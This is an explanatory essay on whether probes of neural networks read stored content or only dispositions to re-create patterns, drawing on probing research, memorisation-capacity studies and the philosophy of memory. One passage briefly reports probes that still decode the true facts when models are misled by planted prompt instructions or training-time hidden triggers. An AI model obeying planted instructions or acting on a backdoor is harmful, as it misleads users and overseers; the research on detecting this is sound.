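# Do probes of neural networks recover stored content or only dispositions to re-create a pattern?

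## Weights, activations and what a probe reads

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in the program bit by bit until its outputs are mostly right. The trained network can then, for example, name the sport an athlete plays, although no line of its code lists athletes or sports. To find out what a network holds inside it, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information ("this verb is in the past tense", "this person plays basketball") from the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

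Probes often succeed, and there are two possible explanations. The network may have stored the information, which the probe then found. Or the network may have only a disposition, a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain input, as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water. In that case, the content does not exist in the network until the right input arrives. The network then produces a pattern afresh, and the probe detects it. Which explanation is right, and whether the two really differ, depends in part on which of the network's numbers the probe reads.

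### Numbers that last and numbers that do not

A network's weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for one particular input. If a weight is 0.4 and the number coming in is 2, the product is 0.8. To get a single activation, a real network adds up thousands of such products and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer computes thousands of activations this way in parallel. The activations of one layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces the output.

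The networks behind today's chatbots, called transformers, arrange this in a particular way. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in a table that is itself part of the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a "residual stream": a vector above each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from the stream of one token to the stream of another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's stream separately. Leaving out some technical details,

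stream after a layer = stream before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds.

The stream at each token is a vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A final step turns the vector at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues liken these entries to "memory", because whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The comparison is fair, but this memory lasts only while the network processes one input. The stream is then discarded, and the next input starts again from the table, with the same weights.

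Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", a capable model continues with "basketball". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealised version of how this happens. At the token "Jordan", an attention head brings in the information that the previous token was "Michael". One set of MLP weights responds strongly when both names occur together, and the fixed function after it suppresses stray weak responses. A second set of MLP weights then adds several new patterns to the stream, including one for "plays basketball" and another for "Chicago Bulls player". Another attention head carries these patterns to the last token, where they raise the score of "basketball".

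The prompt never mentions basketball, so Beckmann treats the name as only a trigger and attributes the result mainly to what the weights store. The name is a cue, meaning all or part of an input that leads a network to produce a given pattern. The dispute is about whether "store" is the right verb for what the weights do.

### A probe, worked by hand

A probe for this example gives a probability that the person in the prompt plays basketball. The researcher picks a place in the network, say the residual stream at "Jordan" after the sixth layer, and writes h for the list of activations there. A linear probe then computes

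p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w contains one coefficient for each activation. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient and adds up the products, b is one more number that shifts the total, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any total z into the range between 0 and 1. (Engineers call the numbers in w weights too. They belong to the probe and not to the network, so "coefficients" is the safer word.) Suppose h has only three entries, h = (0.8, −0.2, 0.5), with w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.4. Then

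w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.5,

and p = sigmoid(0.5), which is about 0.62. The probe leans towards "plays basketball" without much confidence. Had a different name led to 0.1 in place of 0.8, with everything else the same, the total would have been −0.9 and p about 0.29.

To find w and b, the researcher collects many names with known answers, runs each through the network, records h, and adjusts the coefficients so that p is high for basketball players and low for everyone else. Suppose Jordan is one of the training examples. The right answer is 1, so the error is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The usual rule is to multiply the error by the matching activation and a step size, then add the result to each coefficient. With a step size of 1, the coefficients move to about (2.30, 0.92, −0.81) and b to about −0.02, and p for Jordan rises to 0.77. The researcher repeats this step over many names until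 the coefficients barely change.

Fitting a probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" for such classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and they compare them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. They also note that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. For more than two possible answers, they replace the sigmoid with softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each answer.

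A good score on the training examples proves little, because a probe with enough coefficients can fit almost any labels. This is a real risk with Inception v3, one of the image networks that Alain and Bengio probed, because its early layers have a few million activations each. So researchers hold back part of the data from training and test the probe on that part. They also need something to compare the score with. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* that whether an accuracy of 87.8% is high or low depends on the probe, the network, and the data used to train each.

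In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built probes that predict whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football from the activations of Pythia 2.8B, a fairly small language model. The team used 1,500 athletes, including only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, a filter that may have let in some lucky guesses. A trained linear probe on the last token of the name predicted the sport well on held-out athletes by layer 6. The team also built a probe without training, by computing its coefficients from the weights of one attention head in layer 16 and the weights that score the words for the three sports. This probe was about 90% accurate by layer 6. Just after layer 1, the sport was hard to read with a linear probe. The surrounding sentence had little effect on accuracy, which dropped only slightly when the team gave the model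 a name alone.

### From word tables to activations

The earliest probes read word vectors, lists of numbers that stay the same for a given word in every sentence, rather than activations computed from a sentence. Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, both about word vectors. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on such vectors in seven languages to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech, case and tense. The English word "put" can be present or past, but the classifier had only one vector for it, so it had to give the same answer every time.

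Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, did the same with facts about the world. Their word vectors came from 100 billion tokens of news text, and their facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities came from Freebase, a public database. They trained the classifier on 60% of the places, used 20% to tune the method and tested on the remaining 20%. On yes-or-no facts about countries, the classifier was right 90% of the time, a modest gain over the 86% scored by always guessing the more common answer. A model that received the Freebase facts themselves as input scored 96%. The gain was clearer on numerical facts, where the classifier misplaced a country by 22% of the length of the ranking, compared with about a third for the baseline.

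The classifier predicted telephone calling codes very well, because calling codes follow geography, but did worse than the baseline on countries' numeric ISO codes, which are close to arbitrary. A probe for calling codes can therefore succeed on vectors that quite possibly contain a lot about location and nothing about telephones, so the label a researcher gives a probe is a hypothesis about what it has picked up.

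Both papers probed numbers stored during training, so the table held a vector for "Italy" even when nothing was being computed. In 2016, several groups turned to activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Alain and Bengio put probes at layer after layer of image networks to ask "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input got 99% of the test pictures wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the output. The set-up has changed little since. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in program code, describes one linear probe after each layer as the usual practice for language models. It lists uses from studying hallucinations to reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

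Researchers continued to use the language of storage when they moved from word tables to activations. Belinkov quotes a 2018 study in which Conneau and colleagues take a successful probe to mean that the network "is storing readable tense information" in the vectors it creates. But a word table stores something between uses, while the activations for a sentence are gone once the network has processed it.

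### What reaches the probe

A probe on activations reads only what the weights and the cue produce together, not the weights themselves. For example, a weight of 0.4 and an input of 2 give 0.8, and so do a weight of 0.8 and an input of 1. The probe receives 0.8 in both cases, so its output can't show how much of that value is due to the weight and how much to the input.

The probe whose coefficients Google DeepMind computed from the model's weights also reads activations, which don't exist until somebody enters a name. The difference between layer 1 and layer 6 shows that probes read activations rather than weights. Training had already fixed the weights of layers 2 to 6, but the sport became easy to read only after those layers had processed the name.

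In terms of information, a network's layers only bring out what was already in the input. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If Z depends on X only by way of Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does, so a layer cannot add information about a picture that the previous layer had lost. Deeper layers instead put the information into a convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as a page of computer code. The code contains more information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph.

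The theorem implies that if only one athlete is named Michael Jordan, then in the strict sense the name already contains the information about his sport. Anyone with a complete list of athletes and their sports could look it up. Saying that the activations contain information about basketball is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because the same is true of the two words "Michael Jordan". The name doesn't include the list, so the interesting question is what supplied the link between the name and the sport.

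### Four claims

Suppose a probe applied to the token "Jordan" outputs "plays basketball", and is equally accurate for athletes who were not in its training data. People take such a result to support any of four claims.

- The information is decodable: some probe can predict it from the activations.
- It comes from the network, and not from what the probe learned in its own training or from what the cue gave away.
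- The network uses it, which is to say that it makes a difference to what the network goes on to do.
- The network stores it: the weights keep it between one occasion of use and the next.

A successful probe directly shows only that information can be decoded from the network's activations. If a prompt begins "The basketball star Michael Jordan", the answer is already in the input. A flexible enough probe can also learn associations of its own, so researchers use control tasks to test how well it does on meaningless labels. Even when the network does contribute something, that contribution need not be learned. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with random weights, and found that its layers cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. The weights could not have stored anything about digits before training, but they happened to transform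 the images in a way that made them easier for a linear classifier to tell apart.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, yet the pond does nothing with the word. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately, after the network is finished, and measure its accuracy without reference to the task the network performs. To find out whether "plays basketball" matters to the model's answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

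Storage is the hardest of the four claims for a probe to establish, because it concerns the times when the network is doing something else. It also isn't simply a stronger version of the other claims. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented athlete, states that she plays basketball, and later asks for her sport. The information may well be decodable, and the network may use it to answer correctly, but the weights have never held anything about her. While the model works on a soup recipe, a probe will presumably find no trace of Michael Jordan in its activations, yet something about its weights means the model will still answer correctly the next time someone asks about him.

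Beckmann describes what the weights hold in two ways in the same passage. The fact that Jordan plays basketball is "encoded in the model's weights" whatever the model is processing, and it is there "as a standing disposition". Borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of belief, Beckmann tentatively suggests that probes on the residual stream find occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, while the weights hold dispositional beliefs, which a person or system has even when they are inactive. Beckmann leaves the careful version to later work.

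Others would deny that both descriptions can be correct. On one view, the weights store content, the cue retrieves it, and a properly controlled probe recovers what was there before anyone typed the name. On a rival view, the weights hold only lasting dispositions. The pattern for "plays basketball" is created when the name arrives, and between such occasions there is no content to recover. A more sceptical view is that decodable information is not necessarily represented, because the network itself may not use what a scientist can extract from it. In that case, a successful probe has not yet shown any content, whether stored or newly created.

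## The view that probes recover stored content

Anyone who holds that a probe recovers stored content has to show that the pattern it detects is about something, such as basketball, and that this content came from the weights. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a physical state about something. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts many of them by whether they are based on the state's causes or its effects.

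On the information-based account, what a state represents depends on what causes it. A state represents X if it carries information about X, meaning it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. For instance, some neurons in the visual system fire mainly when an edge of a certain orientation is in view, so they represent edges of that orientation. Theorists disagree about which conditions are relevant. Some, following Fred Dretske, use correlations in the current environment, while those who hold teleological theories use correlations in the environment where the system evolved or learned. For a neural network, the learning environment would presumably be the training data.

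Information theory puts a number on the correlation. Suppose half of the athletes in a test play basketball. Before looking at the activations A, one is uncertain by exactly 1 bit about whether a given athlete plays (X). If a probe is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits. Writing H for uncertainty,

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A) ≥ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about the athlete's sport. On the information-based account, a probe that works on new examples is direct evidence of content, because it detects the kind of correlation on which the account bases content. Chalmers thinks the account suits perception better than abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and mentions the common objection that correlations are easy to find.

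### Reading propositions from activations

A probe for the concept "key" can't distinguish "the key is in the chest" from "the key is not in the chest". A probe that distinguishes them has to recover a proposition, a complete claim that is true or false. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, built such probes for two language models, BART and T5. One of their tests used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. A game might describe a chest with a key in it, then continue with "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, although this isn't written anywhere in the text.

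The probe had to label propositions such as contains(chest, key) as true, false or unknown. It took two vectors as input. For the first, the researchers put the proposition into words, ran them through the same model, and averaged the activations. The second was the average of the activations at the places where the game's text mentions the chest and the key. A linear method then used both vectors to score each label.

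On T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, and it recovered the complete state of the game 53.8% of the time. With a randomly initialised network, the figures were 74.5% and 11.3%. Training on ordinary text seems to have mattered more than training on the games. The probe recovered 38.9% of complete states from a T5 that had never trained on the games, compared with 14.4% from the best network trained on the games alone. The trained network's advantage was smaller in the other test bed, where the texts describe people pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probe was right about 75.5% of beakers, compared with 64.9% for a random network and 62.7% for a guess that nothing had changed.

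Li and colleagues also swapped the activations for one beaker between two stories, so that the combined state described two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was then consistent 75% of the time with both beakers being empty, up from 38% or less. Other researchers have similarly read the squares of an Othello board from a network.

Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the method in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) recovers the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Separate probes find the names and the occupations. The method then matches them by comparing their activations along a small set of directions, the "binding subspace", where the activations for "Greg" resemble those for "nurse" but not those for "physicist". Probes fitted on simple template sentences still worked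 when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

They also tried three settings in which models give answers that don't match the text: instructions planted in the prompt, hidden triggers planted during training, and gender bias. The decoded propositions still matched the text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for gender bias. Asking the model directly worked well when the person fitted the stereotype and much worse when the person did not, while the method of Feng and colleagues held up better. These results support the view that probes recover stored content, because a probe that correctly decodes "nurse" when the model answers wrongly can't just be detecting what the model is about to output.

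A later paper, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), complicates this picture. Tang, Zhao and colleagues gave the model CodeLlama-13B texts about seven boxes whose contents change, each ending with a question about one box, and probed the last token before the answer. Probes for the location of each object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). Probes for the contents of the box in question were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). The model therefore seems to gather the facts about one box when the question arrives, rather than keep a running record of all seven.

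The difference from the 2021 result may come from the type of model. The earlier probes read the encoders of BART and T5, which process the whole text at once, so the activations at an early mention of a beaker can reflect later events. CodeLlama, like most chatbots, processes text from left to right, so its activations at an early mention can reflect only the text up to that point.

All these propositions came from the prompt, and Li and colleagues say that they did not test background knowledge. Their probes support the claim that activations have content, but evidence that the network stores content would have to come from recovering facts that are not in the prompt.

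### Facts that the prompt leaves out

"Michael Jordan plays" is such a prompt. In Beckmann's idealised account, once attention has brought the two names together, an MLP layer detects the full name and then adds attributes such as "plays basketball". For example, suppose "Michael" and "Jordan" each have strength 1, and the layer adds the strengths and subtracts 1. The full name gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. "Michael" with "Phelps" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and "Jordan" alone, as in a text about the country, also gives 0.

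Beckmann argues that the usual picture of deep learning, which Beckmann calls feature combination, fits only the detecting step. In this picture, a network builds complex features out of simple ones, such as a circle out of edges. But no combination of "Michael" and "Jordan" yields "Chicago Bulls". In the second step, which Beckmann calls feature recall, an active input feature scales a list of stored weights, and the result activates the associated output features. The association can be a contingent fact, a necessary one (such as the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried"), or an error.

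The difficulty is that both steps use the same operation, multiplication by a matrix. Here is a matrix with two input features and two output features:

| | plays basketball | is American |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 1 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the Jordan feature has strength 2 and the Williams feature has strength 1. One can work out the result column by column:

- plays basketball = 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6
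- is American = 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

Read this way, each column is a detector. It specifies how much each input counts towards one output. One can also go row by row:

2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, 2) + (0, 1) = (6, 3).

Now each row looks like an entry in a reference book, and the input determines how strongly to copy it out. If only the Jordan feature is active, with strength 1, the output is the Jordan row, (3, 1). The two calculations always agree, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether a matrix detects or retrieves.

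Beckmann considers accepting that the difference is only one of interpretation, but also sketches a way to make it a matter of fact. Recall should depend mostly on one input, and combination on many. For output k, the connectivity ratio is

CR_k = max_i |w_ik| / Σ_i |w_ik|,

which is the largest weight in column k divided by the sum of all weights in that column, ignoring minus signs. A ratio near 1 suggests recall and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. In the example, "plays basketball" scores 3/(3 + 0) = 1, and "is American" scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the lowest score possible with two inputs.

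The second score is lower only because Williams is American too. The matrix links Jordan to "is American" in the same way as it links him to "plays basketball". If a model linked a thousand players to basketball with equal weights, the ratio for "plays basketball" would be 0.001, and a textbook case of recall would count as combination. Beckmann mentions a variant that could avoid this, in which each weight is first multiplied by the current strength of its input. With only Jordan active, both outputs would then score 1.

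Beckmann proposes testing whether high ratios in a trained model go with recognisable cases of retrieval, and whether the ratios fall into two separate clusters, but did not carry out either test. Both would first require splitting the activations into features, since a single neuron usually takes part in several. For now, feature recall is a natural way to describe the Michael Jordan case, but one can also describe the same multiplication in terms of detectors, without mentioning storage.

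### The counting argument

Another argument for storage doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a matrix. Coin tosses can set the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, which allows 2^1000 possible sets of answers. A network can then be trained on one set until it answers every question correctly. If the coins had landed differently, the correct answers would have changed but the questions and the network's design would not, so only the weights could have made the difference.

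Each setting of the weights gives one set of answers, so two different tables can't share a setting. A design that can learn any of the tables therefore needs at least 2^1000 distinguishable settings, which means its weights must store at least 1,000 bits. If each weight can take 256 values, or 8 bits, the network needs at least 125 weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the general form. For N facts, each with T equally likely answers,

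log2 |W| ≥ N log2 T,

where |W| is the number of possible weight settings. They also prove a version for networks that make mistakes. In the coin example, a network that is right 90% of the time still needs about 530 bits, by the same calculation as for the probe above. The coin tosses are essential. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, an engineer could build any single fixed table into the design of a network with no trainable weights at all.

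The information-based account now applies to the weights as well as the activations. The trained weights vary with the table the coins might have produced, so they carry information about it even when nobody is querying the network. This fits how engineers talk about memory. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as a persistent state, written during training or later use, that can afterwards be addressed and influence outputs.

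The argument also applies to probes. Suppose a network learns randomly assigned sports for invented athletes, and a probe trained on half of the athletes correctly identifies the sports of the other half. The probe never saw those pairings, and the sports can't be guessed from the names, so the information must have come from the network's weights.

### How much networks store

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits real networks store. They generated short biographies of invented people, with random details such as birth date, university and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details contained about 47.6 bits. They then trained GPT-2-style networks with between 1 million and 500 million weights on up to 10 million people. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored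 about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure. They point out that a correct output doesn't prove memorisation, since a model might work out 2^100 without having seen the answer. To rule this out, they trained networks on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They then measured how many bits are saved by using the trained network's predictions to compress a string. If the string compresses to 100 bits, the network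 has memorised 604 bits of it. As the researchers added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits went unused.

On ordinary text, the same networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they memorised less and began to rely on general patterns.

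Other measurements are in the same range. Work going back to 1965 put the limit for single-layer networks at 2 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model, on Qwen2.5-1.5B and gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) runs the calculation in reverse, using the amount of knowledge in a closed model to estimate how many weights it has.

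The newest study also fits the pattern when all the weights are counted. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise a set of random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). The number of facts grew exponentially with the network's width (the length of the vector at each token), but every person or place had its own token, and so its own row in the word table. When they counted all the weights, including the table, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for the six largest sets of facts.

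Their largest network memorised 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, which comes to about 700,000 bits. It had only 4,617 weights outside the word table, and even at 32 bits each, those could hold no more than about 148,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore have been in the word table.

### Where the information is, and in what form

Counting can sometimes narrow down where a network stores information, but only to a part large enough to hold it. The location also varies between networks. When Allen-Zhu and Li entirely removed the MLP layers, where many researchers think facts are stored, networks trained on each fact 1,000 times still stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures per fact, removing those layers reduced storage per weight by more than a third. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that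 a one-layer transformer can hold a full set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, as long as the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

Their construction also shows why a fact needn't have any weights of its own. In the table above, Jordan had a row to himself because the network represented him by a single input. Suppose it represents Jordan by the vector (1, 1) and Williams by (1, −1), and the outputs are "basketball" and "tennis". This matrix stores both sports:

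| | basketball | tennis |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| input 2 | 1 | −1 |

For Jordan, the result is (1 + 1, 1 − 1) = (2, 0), which means basketball. For Williams, it is (1 − 1, 1 + 1) = (0, 2), which means tennis. Both answers are right, but all four weights contribute to both, and no row or single number in the matrix is the fact about Jordan.

With more facts, the vectors for different names overlap, and the other facts interfere with each answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that for random vectors this interference stays manageable. A square matrix with d² weights can hold close to d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, but only d if each name has its own input.

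Researchers can edit individual facts in trained models, which might suggest that each fact is stored in a particular place. But Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, warn that a component can strongly affect recall because it is one important step in a process spread over the network. Such a component may help retrieve a fact without storing all of it.

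The counting argument also leaves open the form in which the weights carry the information. Unlike coin tosses, real facts can be related, and a network can save space by deriving some from others. Basareh and colleagues found that, for all but the smallest sets of facts, narrower networks were enough when the relations were symmetric, meaning that "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A".

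A network can store even random facts in more than one way. Suppose it has to learn whether Ann plays basketball and whether Ben does. It could store both answers, or it could store Ann's answer and whether Ben's is the same, then work out Ben's when asked. Both schemes take two bits and never make a mistake, but in the second, neither bit alone records whether Ben plays basketball.

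## The view that networks keep only dispositions to re-create patterns

The counting argument shows that a network's weights carry information between uses, but not that they carry it as content. The rival view, that the weights hold only dispositions, comes from the philosophy of human memory, where it arose in opposition to the idea that people remember by preserving the content of an experience. The philosophers on both sides wrote about people and brains, so applying their arguments to artificial networks is an inference.

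### The causal theory of memory

In the first half of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that an account of remembering had no need to mention anything stored in the head. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued otherwise in a 1966 paper called "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote their three conditions. Put simply, someone remembers an event if and only if

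- the person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy;
- the person observed the event (or, if it was something private such as an itch, had it);
- the experience helped to produce a state in the person, or a series of states, which in turn helped to produce the present representation.

The third condition makes this a causal theory. *Beyond the Causal Theory?* (Michaelian and Robins, 2018) explains the need for it with the case of Roger, who sees a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. The accident also leaves him prone to making up stories about his life, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Roger meets the first two conditions, but he isn't remembering the show, because seeing it did nothing to produce the story.

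Remembering also requires the right kind of causal connection. Suppose Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane now tells him about it. The show caused Roger's present knowledge by way of Lane, but Roger has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher, who discuss a similar case, conclude that the causal chain must run through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in the person and that helps produce the later recall. Roger can still be remembering if Lane reminds him of the show, even at length, as long as such a trace also contributes to his recall.

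The trace also needs the right content. Suppose a hypnotist at the show made Roger so suggestible that he later accepts whatever Lane says about it. The show has then left a lasting state in Roger that helps to produce his account, but that state is suggestibility, not memory. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher require the trace to represent the event and to supply the content of the later memory. They call the trace a "structural analogue" of what the person experienced, meaning only that it has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Michaelian and Robins drop this requirement as a dated claim about how representation works. They take the core of the theory to be that each memory has a distinct trace with distinct content, which lasts from the experience to the recall. In some later versions, content can fade, so that someone who once remembered getting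 a bicycle may remember only getting a present, but no new content can appear between the experience and the recall.

The trace does not have to be in a brain. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who receive a metal box from a factory at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. When connected to the box, they remember as we do, without consulting it.

This makes it easier to apply the theory to an artificial network, with training as the experience, the weights as the trace and the prompt as the cue. A probe that decodes "plays basketball" from the name "Michael Jordan" would then recover content that the weights have preserved since training. If the prompt reads "The basketball star Michael Jordan", the network is more like Roger after his talk with Lane, because the prompt has just supplied the information.

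### Memories that nobody stored

The main difficulty for the theory is that people often remember things they never experienced, and these errors follow a pattern. In *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, De Brigard describes a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens, who asked participants to wait in an academic office. The researchers had arranged every object in it, some typical of an office, such as a telephone, and some not, such as a cowboy hat. In a surprise test in another room, participants had to pick out from a list the objects they had seen. They were more likely to "remember" an object that had not been there if it was typical of an office.

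A defender of the causal theory can treat these cases as failures of memory. But De Brigard argues that the brain produces accurate and false memories in the same way, by using general knowledge to fill in what it has lost or never took in. For example, someone remembering an office might fill in a telephone, which is a good guess for most offices.

Sutton and Windhorst add a case in which the wrong causal history makes a memory more accurate. A witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. A friend later mentions that the car was green, and the witness then remembers it as green. By the standards of the causal theory, the correct colour has the wrong history because it came from the friend, whereas the mistaken colour came from seeing the crash, as the theory requires.

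Some philosophers, called simulationists, think remembering doesn't require a trace at all. In Kourken Michaelian's version, a person remembers an event if a reliable, properly functioning system for representing their personal past produces a representation of it. De Brigard agrees that people reconstruct their memories, but doesn't agree that traces are unnecessary.

### Why some trace is still needed

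The philosopher Norman Malcolm had already questioned the need for traces in 1977. Suppose you say that a boat capsized last week, and someone asks how you know. "I saw it happen" is a good causal explanation, even though it doesn't refer to anything that lasted in your brain from last week until now. Malcolm argued that if the explanation is complete without a trace, there is no reason to believe in one.

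De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, replies that Malcolm considers only successful recall. Suppose your friend Mary, whose eyesight is as good as yours, stood next to you and watched the same boat, but only you remember it. "I saw it happen" is true of both of you, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps Mary wasn't paying attention, or afterwards took a drug that impaired her memory or suffered a brain injury. Any such explanation refers to something that happened between the event and the recall.

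De Brigard compares this to two people who swallow cyanide, only one of whom dies. The cyanide is enough to explain the death until someone asks why the other person survived. Answering that requires identifying a difference inside their bodies. For example, the survivor may have had a lot of hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12 that binds cyanide, in her blood.

Drug experiments support the same conclusion. When an animal recalls something, the memory becomes open to change for a while. De Brigard cites evidence that propranolol, given during this period, can remove a conditioned response tied to one context while leaving other memories intact. Such a specific effect is hard to explain unless something in the animal's brain was linked to that one experience.

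Like the counting argument, this reasoning shows only that there is a lasting cause. De Brigard takes three conditions for a memory trace from Malcolm: it must help cause the recall, it must keep the content of the experience unchanged, and its structure must match what the person remembers. Mary's case supports only the first. A drug that stops her from recalling the boat could have erased stored content or just removed a disposition, and her behaviour would be the same either way.

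### Traces as dispositions

In *Reconstructing Memory* (2011), De Brigard rejects the picture of the mind as a storehouse that keeps representations until someone needs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* gives the seventeenth-century scientist Robert Hooke as an extreme example of this picture. Hooke thought that ideas in memory were material bodies of a definite size, laid down on coils in the brain, with no two in the same place.

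For De Brigard, a memory trace is the disposition of a network of neurons to return, more or less, to its state during the original experience when the right cue arrives. A dry lump of sugar is soluble without containing a stored episode of dissolving. Likewise, on this view, a person who remembers a boat has a brain that will produce a certain pattern of activity if someone asks about boats, but the brain need not contain a representation of the boat beforehand. De Brigard accepts that this blurs the distinction between a trace and the process of retrieving it.

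The words "more or less" allow for mistakes. Neurons that were active during the experience connect to many others, some of which may also become active when the pattern returns. In this way, a person whose brain is working normally can remember a telephone in an office that had none.

### An index without a copy

A disposition needs an underlying mechanism. Sugar's solubility, for example, depends on how its molecules interact with water. De Brigard takes the mechanism for memory from the hippocampal indexing theory, which Teyler and DiScenna proposed in 1986. The theory concerns the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the hippocampus, a much smaller structure deeper inside.

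When you see a boat capsize, your visual cortex processes its shape and colour, and your auditory cortex processes the sounds. Some neurons in the hippocampus, called the index, are active at the same time and form connections with the active neurons in the cortex. These connections become stronger over time. A few days later, someone asks whether you have ever seen a boat capsize. The question reactivates part of the cortical pattern, the activity spreads to the index, and the index reactivates the rest of the pattern, so you remember the boat.

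De Brigard thinks the index works like the one at the back of a book, which leads to the right pages but doesn't contain what is on them. One could instead take the index itself to be stored content. The neuroscientist David Marr suggested in the 1970s that the hippocampus keeps a "simple memory", a sketchy version of the event, rather like a compressed photograph. De Brigard objects that something would then have to decompress it, and nobody knows what would. A second copy of what the cortex already represents would also be redundant, and the hippocampus is probably too small and too simple to represent everything the cortex can.

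De Brigard also cites a 2014 study in which Huffman and Stark in effect probed human brains. They tried to decode what people were remembering from patterns of brain activity, but could not do so from the hippocampus alone. This fits the idea of an index without content, but a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a finer measurement or a better decoder might have found content there.

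De Brigard describes the index as a set of "conditional instructions or dispositions" for reactivating the cortex. "Dispositions" is the safer term, because an instruction normally has content of its own, so storing instructions would reintroduce the stored content that the theory is supposed to avoid.

### The song and its meaning

A network could be disposed to bring back a content or a vehicle, which is the physical state that has the content. De Brigard thinks it is disposed to bring back the vehicle, and gives an example from his own life. Before learning English, he memorised the chorus of the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" without knowing what it meant. Years later, when he knew English, he heard the song again, remembered the words and sang along, and in doing so understood them for the first time.

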